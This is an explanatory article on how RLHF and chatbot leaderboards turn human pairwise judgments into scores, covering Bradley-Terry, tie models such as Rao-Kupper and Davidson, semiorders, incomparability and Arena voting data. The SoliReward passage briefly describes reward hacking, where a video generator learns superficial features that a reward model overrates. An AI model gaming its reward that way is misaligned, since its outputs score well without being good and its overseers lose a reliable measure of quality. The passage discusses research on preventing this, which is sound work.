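# Ties, incomparability and intransitive cycles in human judgments of model outputs

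## How comparisons of outputs become a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People read two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any output a score, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs with high scores. Public leaderboards also turn people's comparisons into scores, but each score rates a whole language model rather than one output.

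Turning comparisons into a single score assumes that people can rank any two outputs and that their preferences never form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Ties fit these assumptions imperfectly, while pairs that a person cannot rank violate the first and cyclic preferences violate the second.

Suppose a woman asks a model how to tell her ageing father to stop driving. Output A is candid and practical. It advises her to name the near-misses she has seen, offer to book a driving assessment, and bring a plan for how he will get to the shops. Output B is gentle and less specific. It dwells on what the car means to him and advises her to pick a quiet moment and listen. Output A+ is the same as A except that it corrects one small flaw, a sentence that appeared twice. Output C is short and suggests that she ask his doctor to raise the subject.

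Developers can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. When a prompt has no right answer, they use preferences instead, as Lambert says in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*.

### Collecting the comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, the rule that tells the system how well it is doing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is difficult for complex tasks because success is hard to define formally and a system can exploit loopholes in a badly written rule. Comparisons avoid the problem because a person can often recognise good behaviour without being able to specify it.

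The modern form of the method predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

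Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 training prompts. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs (four outputs give 6 pairs, nine give 36) and trained a reward model to predict the winner of each pair.
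3. The language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the score. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose one to continue with, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

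People often disagree about which output is better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues measured only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. Random choices between two outputs would agree 50% of the time. A usable model of comparisons therefore has to predict how often people choose an output, because it cannot predict every choice.

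### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, and the chance that one option is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two outputs and d for the difference s(A) − s(B). Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

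Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.5. The difference is 0.7, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.497), or about 0.67, so about two readers in three should choose A. Bai and colleagues convert scores to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, at about 174 points per unit of score. A therefore leads B by about 122 points.

Training works backwards from choices to scores. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

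loss = −ln P(chosen output over rejected output)

Suppose the model predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 0.67. If she does, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.40. If she chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.33, or about 1.11, and training makes a larger adjustment, raising B's score and lowering A's. If 67 out of a hundred labellers choose A, the adjustments cancel out when the predicted probability is 0.67, which corresponds to a modest score difference of ln(67/33), or about 0.71. In practice, reward models are neural networks that take the prompt and the output as input, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar outputs that nobody has compared.

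If output C has a score of 0.1, the model predicts that readers will choose B over C about 60% of the time and A over C about 75% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C. The odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C multiply to give 3 to 1 for A over C. This uses data efficiently if people's choices fit together in that way, which is a strong assumption.

Researchers make small changes to the Bradley-Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues, for example, added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other. Some later methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also commonly use this formula.

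### Leaderboards

The same formula ranks whole models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website where a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. They chose pairwise votes because a consistent grading scale is hard to set across so many people. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Arena, the company that now runs it, counted more than five million votes by February 2026.

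The fitting procedure treats each vote as a game between two models and finds the scores that best predict all the results. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still uses Bradley-Terry and counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. The company also adds terms to the formula to account for known distortions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records one such term for a bias towards the answer on the left, which appeared in a new stream of votes in May.

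Arena's current ranking method gives every model its own rank in the published table, and a separate column shows the range of ranks that the statistical uncertainty allows. Two models whose ranges overlap count as tied. Such a tie means that the votes so far are not enough to establish which model ranks higher, and it could occur even if no voter had ever pressed a tie button.

### What a score requires of the judgments

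Decision theorists have exact terms for what these procedures assume. A person *prefers* A to B if she judges A better. She is *indifferent* between them if she judges them equally good, so that a small improvement to either settles the choice. For example, she should then prefer A+, a slightly improved version of A, to B.

A rater's judgments are *complete* if, for any two outputs, she either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if, whenever she prefers A to B and either prefers B to C or is indifferent between B and C, she also prefers A to C. Judgments with both properties form a *total order*, a ranking from best to worst in which outputs may share a place. Mathematicians often call this a total preorder and reserve "total order" for rankings without shared places. Judgments that are transitive but leave some pairs unranked form a *partial order*. In a family tree, for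 example, a grandmother comes before her grandson, but two cousins have no order between them.

A score represents a person's judgments if the better output always has the higher number and equally good outputs have the same number. Such a score can exist only if her judgments are complete and transitive. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so if she can neither rank A and B nor call them equally good, any scores assigned to them will imply a judgment she didn't make. Circular preferences also rule out a score. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A's score must be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

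The two conditions are also sufficient when the number of options is finite, as it is for texts up to a given length. Each output's score can be the number of outputs, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If she ranks A+ first, then A and B level, then C, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1, which reproduce her ranking.

Bradley-Terry applies the ordering requirement to how often people choose one output over another, rather than to each judgment. Under its formula, people choose A over B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher score, so the majority choices must form a total order. The fitting procedure returns the closest scores it can find, even when no set of scores fits the data.

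RLHF needs somewhat more than a ranking, because training maximises average reward, and an average depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on which is higher. The classic justification for such a scale is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. In addition to completeness and transitivity, it requires two conditions, continuity and independence, on how a person ranks gambles. Lambert draws the sweeping conclusion that "essentially none" of the four conditions holds in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive and have many dimensions. Completeness and transitivity determine whether a ranking exists, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned completeness.

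### Four possible answers

Without completeness, a comparison has four possible answers. Drago and colleagues, who take the classification from the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, list them as follows:

- the first output is better;
- the second output is better;
- the two are equally good;
- none of these holds, and the person cannot rank the pair.

The fourth answer is *incomparability*. A partial order or a reward with several components can represent it, but a single score cannot.

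Most interfaces never ask for it. The table sets out what four projects offered beyond the choice of a winner.

| Project | Task | "Equally good" | "Cannot be ranked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Choose between two clips | Yes; counts as half a choice for each clip | Yes, but the pair never enters the database |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rank four to nine outputs | Yes, as a shared rank | No |
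| Bai and colleagues | Choose between two responses and mark how strongly | No; the weakest preferences do not enter the dataset | No |
| Chiang and colleagues | Vote between two anonymous models | Yes, with a further button for "both are bad" | No |

The oldest project in the table is the only one that offered all four answers, but its researchers discarded the fourth. This practice continues in the experiments of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), where people compared an agent's behaviour on a simple delivery map and the researchers excluded pairs answered with "can't tell". NVIDIA's annotation tool for models that interpret driving clips has five graded options with a tie in the middle, an option to mark both outputs as bad, and a way to skip the match. An annotator might skip because she found the pair impossible to rank or because she was tired.

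Ranking tasks constrain people further. When a contractor ranks nine outputs, the 36 resulting pairs cannot contain a cycle, because positions in a list are always transitive. She also has to give every output a position. The data are therefore complete and transitive whatever she thinks, so they are not evidence that her judgments were complete and transitive.

For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers instructions for comparing two outputs that are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Labellers should ask which output is more likely to hurt the user and, if the task does not make this clear, "mark these outputs as tied". Some of these pairs may be equally bad, while in others the labeller may have no way to weigh one kind of harm against another, but both kinds of pair get the same label.

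More answers are lost between collection and training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how developers often reduce rankings to pairs with one chosen and one rejected output, and Lambert reports in his lecture that almost everyone now trains on data in that form. The Bradley-Terry loss above accepts only a winner and a loser.

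Some leaderboard votes have changed in the same way. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and in May it began to count the resulting votes. It discards comparisons that the user skips, so every vote it keeps from this source has a winner. If the woman with the ageing father could not choose between outputs A and B there, her answer would not count toward the leaderboard.

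## What a tie records and how it is modelled

In Arena's main mode, the woman with the ageing father could also press "tie" or "both are bad". If she can't choose between the candid output A and the gentle output B, she will probably press "tie". A voter who finds the two equally good would press it too, and so might one who noticed no difference or got bored halfway through. The log would contain the same label for all of them.

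Voters often use the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons. In a public log of about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller site with the same buttons, which ran for four days at a conference and online. Of its 1,291 valid votes, 12% were ties and 10% were "both are bad".

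### What voters mean by a tie

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as evidence that two players are about equally strong, so every draw moves their ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this assumption holds for language models. They used three sets of Arena votes: about 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. Roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

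The researchers ran four rating systems on each set in chronological order. Before each vote, the system predicted a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings, then updated them after the vote. The researchers then repeated the runs without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted a draw as an outcome to predict.

The predictions improved, with an average relative gain of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry and less for the other two systems. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. The absolute gain was small, with Bradley-Terry going from 46.3% correct to 47.3% on the web-search votes. Still, leaving about a third of the votes out of the ratings did not make the predictions worse, which suggests that draws carried little information about which model was stronger.

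Draws depended more on the prompt than on how close the two models' ratings were. GPT-4.1 rated the prompts of 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Relative to a baseline, draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, for example, both models will answer "Lima" and the voter has no reason to prefer either answer. The gap between the models' ratings hardly mattered. Draws became rarer only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, and then only by 4 to 11%.

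The most subjective prompts were more likely than others to produce a winner. One might expect people to struggle to rank two answers to such prompts, such as a request for advice on talking to an ageing father, so this is some evidence that most draws on Arena are not hard choices. The evidence is weak because a voter who cannot rank two answers may still pick one.

Tang and colleagues have a single category for draws and do not say whether it includes "both are bad" votes. It probably does, because in the log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed, the two labels together made up 35.7% of the votes, in the middle of the 30 to 40% range, while ties alone fell well below it. If the category does include both, it combines votes that two answers were equally good with votes that both were poor. Draws should then also be more common on very hard prompts, where both models would often fail. Tang and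 colleagues found no significant rise there, but they may have missed one because they had only 3,000 votes spread over six levels of difficulty.

"Both are bad" votes follow a different trend from ties. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed the 1,260,967 votes in their log that compared two unchanging models, either dated versions that vendors publish as fixed or models with published weights. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat (−0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.22) and the share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points. "Both are bad" votes became more common in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, rising from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

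The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the prompt's language, content and difficulty, and when they looked only at easy English prompts, so harder prompts do not seem to explain it. It also appeared when they compared the same voter's verdicts on the same pair of models more than a month apart, although they could identify voters only by network address. They conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved. Across the platform, the average model of August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

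Their model of the vote explains why the two labels can move separately. Let q(A) and q(B) be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality she will accept. She votes "both are bad" when the better answer falls short, that is, when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

and otherwise she picks the better one. The difference between q(A) and q(B) plays no part in the rejection. A voter may think A far better than B and still reject both, so a "both are bad" vote can hide a clear preference. The data fit this reading, since the extra rejections came out of the votes for a winner. Among the votes that still named a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend, so voters had not become worse at telling the models apart. An analyst who merges "both are bad" with "tie" will therefore record some clear preferences as equality.

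The formula has no rule for ties. A natural addition is a second threshold, so that a voter who accepts at least one of the two answers reports a tie when the difference between them is too small for her to notice.

### Differences too small to notice

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave this idea a mathematical form in 1956. His example was a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given a row of 401 cups that runs from one cube to five, each cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. She can't taste the difference between any cup and its neighbour, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

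Luce called the resulting structure a *semiorder*. Each option has a value u, and there is a smallest noticeable difference δ. The person prefers A to B exactly when

u(A) > u(B) + δ

and when neither option leads by more than δ, she calls them a tie.

Suppose the model writes three drafts of output B, each a little less wordy than the last, with values of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2, and the woman notices only differences of at least 1. She has no preference between the first and second drafts, or between the second and third, because each pair differs by only 0.6. But she prefers the third to the first, because they differ by 1.2.

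Her preferences can't form a cycle, because every preferred option is higher in value by more than δ. But they violate transitivity in the sense of the previous section, because she prefers the third draft to the first and treats the first and second as tied, yet doesn't prefer the third to the second. If a tie meant equal scores, all three drafts would need the same score, which would contradict her preference for the third over the first. One score per draft is enough if a tie means that two scores differ by less than δ.

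A tie of this kind isn't strictly indifference, because a small improvement to one option may go unnoticed and leave the tie in place. This complicates the small-improvement test for incomparability, which the next section explains.

### Two formulas with room for ties

Luce's rule is deterministic, so it cannot predict how often people will vote each way. Two extensions of Bradley-Terry can, one published by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967 and the other by Roger Davidson in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each.

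Rao and Kupper's model is a noisy version of a semiorder. One can derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a judge perceives the true score difference d plus a random error that follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The judge picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero, which happens with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Rao and Kupper argued that some judges can't detect small differences, so they added a threshold η. The judge picks A only if the perceived difference is above η, picks B only if it is below −η, and otherwise declares a tie.

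Moving the cut-off from zero to η has the same effect as subtracting η from A's lead. Writing θ for e^η, this gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(d))

and a tie takes up the remaining probability:

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / [(1 + θe^(−d)) × (1 + θe^(d))]

When θ is 1 there is no threshold, ties never happen, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson began with a principle that Luce had proposed in 1959, the choice axiom. It requires the odds of A winning against B winning to depend only on the strengths of A and B, so adding a tie button should leave those odds at e^d to 1. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. With θ = 2 and a score difference of 2, its odds are about 12.4 to 1, while e^2 is only about 7.4. Davidson kept the odds fixed and added one more condition, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

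P(tie) = ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

These two conditions determine everything else. If B wins with probability p, then A wins with probability e^d × p, and a tie has probability νe^(d/2) × p. The three must add up to 1, so

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^d + νe^(d/2))

and multiplying this by e^d or by νe^(d/2) gives the other two. With ν = 0, this too reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The constants θ and ν control how often equally good options tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses Davidson's formula as written above, but Chen, Yang and colleagues put 2ν in place of ν, so values of ν from different papers are not always comparable. In the form used here, θ = 2 and ν = 1 both give each outcome a probability of one third when the scores are equal. The table shows the rounded percentage for each outcome as A's lead grows. The lead of 0.7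 matches output A's lead over output B in the earlier example.

| A's lead in score | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins | Rao-Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| 0.7 | 45 / 32 / 23 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 2 | 67 / 24 / 9 | 79 / 15 / 6 |
| 4 | 87 / 12 / 2 | 96 / 3 / 1 |

As the lead d grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model than in Rao and Kupper's. For large leads, it shrinks in proportion to e^(−d/2) in Davidson's model and e^(−d) in Rao and Kupper's. Davidson's formula is a special case of a model, described later, that adds a fourth outcome for incomparable pairs.

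A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a score difference of about 0.58. With the constants above, that lead lowers the probability of a tie only from 33.3% to 32.4% in Davidson's model and to 31.0% in Rao and Kupper's. Even if voters followed one of these formulas exactly, ties would be only weakly related to close ratings unless many votes involved badly mismatched models, so Tang and colleagues' finding about that relationship may be consistent with the formulas. Their finding about easy and objective prompts is harder to reconcile with them, because each formula uses the same constant for ties on every prompt.

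Both formulas also assume that a tie is most likely when two scores are equal. If many people find outputs A and B impossible to rank and press "tie", the fitted scores will move closer together, as if people had found the two equally good.

### Ties on leaderboards

Leaderboards often use a simpler method. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena has fitted Bradley-Terry scores to data with ties by counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. A tie is therefore worth half a win to each model. Chatbot Arena's developers also suggested dropping ties as an alternative.

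Suppose two models meet 100 times, and the first wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. Counting ties as half wins gives a score of 60 to 40, and the Bradley-Terry difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Without the ties the difference is ln(50/30), or about 0.51. The two tie models can reproduce all three counts exactly, with these results:

| Treatment of the 20 ties | Score difference | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
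| Half a win each | 0.41 | 70 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.42 | 74 |
| Dropped | 0.51 | 89 |
| Davidson | 0.51 | 89 |

Davidson's model gives the same result as dropping the ties here because it keeps the odds of winning at 50 to 30. The match is exact only for an isolated pair, because when many models are scored together, their ties also affect Davidson's estimates.

The choice between these treatments depends on what the ties mean. If a tie means that two models did equally well on a prompt, counting it as half a win for each is a reasonable way to summarize how they compare on the prompts people send. If ties mostly come from prompts that any model could answer, dropping them removes little information about the difference in ability.

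Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of these statistical models on about 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 language models, where 20.4% of the comparisons were ties. Allowing for correlations between the language models' performances affected the ranking more than the treatment of ties did. The top of the ranking was stable across versions, while lower positions moved more. But Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen for maximum effect, was enough to change which model ranked first.

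The treatment of ties made a much larger difference to how well the models fitted the data. With a single constant for all pairs, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties. Some pairs of language models evidently tie more often than their scores imply, and others less often. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own threshold. Since 3,455 different pairs had met, separate thresholds would have meant 3,455 extra parameters, so they built each one out of contributions from the two models:

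η(i, j) = g(i)·φ(j) + g(j)·φ(i)

Here g(i) is a short list of numbers that the fitting procedure estimates for model i, and φ(i) is a list of the same length that the researchers fix in advance. Each term is a single number, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The sum of the terms is the same whichever model comes first. A model prone to ties can raise the threshold in all its pairings.

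This generalized model cut the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and also improved the fit to wins and losses. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the version used to rank the top 50 chatbots has 20 tie parameters per model, or 2,580 in total, which is not far below one per pair. The result still shows that closeness of scores is a poor guide to how often two models tie, but it doesn't show whether the extra ties come from easy prompts, similar training or something else.

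Leaderboard methods also have to handle "both are bad" votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes them and counts ordinary ties as half a win. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which trains a model to produce a separate ranking for each prompt, keeps them by using a "grounded" version of Rao and Kupper's formula that includes an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero. The probability of "both are bad" rises when both real models have low scores, so a score also measures how acceptable a model's answers are in absolute terms. Bradley-Terry scores cannot measure this, because adding the same amount to all of them does not change the predicted probabilities.

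The imaginary model is a stable reference point only if voters' standards are stable, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu's results suggest that they aren't. If voters reject the same two models more often each month, a grounded score fitted to recent votes will fall even though neither model has changed. Their remedy is to keep some unchanging pairs of models in circulation and measure the drift on them. When they estimated monthly changes from other models' pairs and subtracted them, the average upward trend for a given model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

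### Training reward models on ties

Developers have usually trained reward models without ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses before training.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when people cannot declare a tie. They assume that people's judgments follow Rao and Kupper's model, and that anyone who would have declared a tie picks an output at random instead. A then receives all the choices of people who prefer it and half of the would-be ties. With enough data, a Bradley-Terry reward model reproduces that share, and the score difference it learns is

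learned difference = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned difference is too small. With θ = 2, a true difference of 2 is learned as about 1.83. With θ = 5, where two thirds of equally good pairs would tie, it is learned as about 1.3. The shortfall never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

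A larger true difference always produces a larger learned one, so the outputs stay in the same order, but the proportions between the differences change. Small differences shrink by a fraction equal to the square of the tie rate between equally good outputs, which is one ninth when θ = 2. Very large differences shrink by almost nothing in relative terms. This matters because RLHF uses the sizes of the differences as well as the order. The same calculation applies to a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win, since it also gives each side half of the ties.

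The assumption that people break ties at random is doubtful. If they tend to pick the longer answer or the one on the left, the reward model will learn that habit as if it were a preference.

The experiments are less convincing than the theorem. Liu and colleagues corrected for the lost difference during training and raised a very small model's accuracy in predicting human choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. But as they point out, their correction is a variant of an existing method that requires the chosen output to win by some margin, so the gain may have little to do with ties specifically. They also wanted to train on ties directly but had no human data that included them, so they used two language models to judge whether the paired responses in Anthropic's public dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, a fourfold difference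 that makes the two models an unreliable substitute for human judges.

Chen, Yang and colleagues studied ties in direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an output's implicit score depends on how much more probable the output has become than it was under the original model. The researchers replaced the usual Bradley-Terry loss with losses based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas. Training with these losses widens the difference between the two outputs' implicit scores when a pair has a winner, and pushes it towards zero when the pair is tied.

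The researchers tested this on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made the results worse, which supports the common practice of leaving such pairs out. When the tied pairs were added with either of the new losses, performance matched that of ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model.

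The new losses also changed how the models treated pairs they had not seen. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, a model's implicit scores correctly identified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties, and they usually favoured one of two tied translations with near-certainty. Training with the Rao-Kupper loss on both kinds of pair lowered accuracy on clear pairs to 75% but raised it to 72% on ties. Since the ties came from near-equal scores on a single metric, these experiments show that the method can learn ties of the simplest kind, but not whether it can handle pairs that people find hard to rank.

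Reward models for video have since used human-labelled ties. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) describes one that models these ties with Rao and Kupper's formula. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training gave many tied pairs a sizeable score difference, while the Rao-Kupper loss clustered their differences near zero and kept large differences for clear wins. The clustering is expected, because the loss penalises large differences on tied pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss with the constant set to 5.

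Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, derived ties from judgments of single videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on a specific point, such as whether the motion was physically plausible. In a test with five annotators, they agreed more often on this task than on comparisons (77% against 55%), and the advantage remained after a correction for chance agreement. The researchers then treated every pass as better than every fail, and any two passes as a tie. For a tied pair, their loss counts half a win for each video, as Chatbot Arena does with tied votes.

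Their aim was to prevent reward hacking, in which a model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. Passes and fails alone don't train a reward model to score all passes alike. It may give some passes very high scores because of a superficial feature, and the video generator will then learn to produce that feature. Adding ties between passes makes their scores more even. The drawback is that the reward model also learns to ignore real differences among acceptable videos, even though no annotator had called those videos equal.

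Lian and colleagues refused to treat two fails as a tie, because one failed video may be much worse than another. The same objection applies to treating "both are bad" votes as ties on a leaderboard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) labels the outputs in a comparison as good, normal or bad and trains the reward model to place each score in the matching range. Two bad outputs can then both score low while one still ranks above the other.

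*RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark, includes a Ties subset that tests how reward models handle prompts with several correct answers and several incorrect ones. A model's score on the subset depends on whether it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

For example, a prompt might ask for a prime number below ten. A reward model that gives 3.1 to "seven", 2.9 to "five" and 1.0 to "nine" passes both tests, because it ranks the answers correctly and the gap of 1.9 between "five" and "nine" is much larger than the spread of 0.2 between the two correct answers. If it gives them 6.0, 3.0 and 1.0, it still ranks the answers correctly but fails the second test. Training on those scores would push a language model harder towards always saying "seven" than towards answering correctly.

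Some evaluations leave out the ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses only the other 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases because the ties do not fit its setup. The subset also covers only equally correct answers, so a reward model could get a perfect score on it and still be unable to represent a pair like outputs A and B, where neither answer is wrong and the woman cannot say which is better.

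## Incomparability and what forced choice does to it

### The small-improvement test

The woman with the ageing father has read outputs A and B and prefers neither. She may find them equally good, or she may be unable to rank them. One way to tell is to show her A+, the version of A without the repeated sentence, which she prefers to A. If she finds A and B equally good, she should also prefer A+ to B, because anything better than one of two equally good outputs is better than the other. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B are incomparable for her rather than equally good.

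This is the small-improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates it with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled the matter for him, as it would have if he had found the two options equally good.

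Suppose the woman cares about two qualities, practicality and gentleness, and scores output A (3, 1) and output B (1, 3) on them. A+ scores (3.2, 1) because removing the repetition makes it a little easier to follow, so it is better than A on practicality and equal on gentleness. If a point of one quality were worth exactly a point of the other to her, A and B would tie with totals of 4, and A+ would beat both with 4.2. If she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she has no such exact rate of exchange.

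Differences too small to notice can produce the same pattern without any incomparability. Like the three drafts of output B in the previous section, A, B and A+ could lie close together on a single scale, with B in the middle. She would then notice the difference between A and A+ but not the smaller differences between B and either of them.

A second improvement removes this ambiguity. Let A++ be a version that she prefers to A+, and let δ be the smallest difference she notices. On a single scale, A++ is more than 2δ above A, and B is at most δ above A because she has no preference between them. So A++ is more than δ above B, and she should prefer it to B. If she doesn't, limited perception on a single scale cannot explain her judgments.

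### Several utility functions instead of one

A person who cannot say exactly how to weigh two qualities against each other may still rule out some weights. Suppose the woman would give practicality a weight w between 0.3 and 0.7, and gentleness a weight of 1 − w. The table shows each output's weighted score at three values of w.

| Weight on practicality | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.66 |
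| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 0.7 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.54 |

If she prefers one output to another only when it wins at every weight she accepts, she prefers A+ to A and cannot rank either against B. A would beat B at every weight only if its practicality rose from 3 to about 5.7.

The same arithmetic shows why the small-improvement test can miss incomparable pairs. If she accepted only weights from 0.48 to 0.52, she still couldn't rank A and B, but A+ would beat B at every weight. A smaller improvement might have left A+ and B unranked. So the test can provide evidence of incomparability, but not finding any doesn't establish that two options are equally good.

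Economists have generalised this idea to gambles. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out a general representation of the preferences that result. Instead of one utility function, the person has a set U of them. In the notation of Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, she finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q exactly when

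E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

where E[u(p)] is the average utility of p's possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. She strictly prefers p if the inequality holds for every function in the set and is strict for at least one. If some functions favour p and others favour q, she cannot rank them. When U contains a single function, her preferences are complete again.

In Truman Bewley's version, the judge knows how much she values each outcome but not how likely it is, so she has one utility function but a set Π of probability distributions. She finds p at least as good as q exactly when p's average utility is at least as high as q's under every distribution in Π.

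Two gambles from Nielsen and Rigotti's experiments can illustrate both versions. One pays $14 if a dictionary's word of the day is not a verb and $2 if it is. The other pays $9 if the word is not a verb and $11 if it is. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and thinks the chance of a verb is between 30% and 40%. At 30%, the average payoffs are $10.40 and $9.60, so the first gamble is better. At 40%, they are $9.20 and $9.80, so the second is better. On Bewley's account, she cannot rank them.

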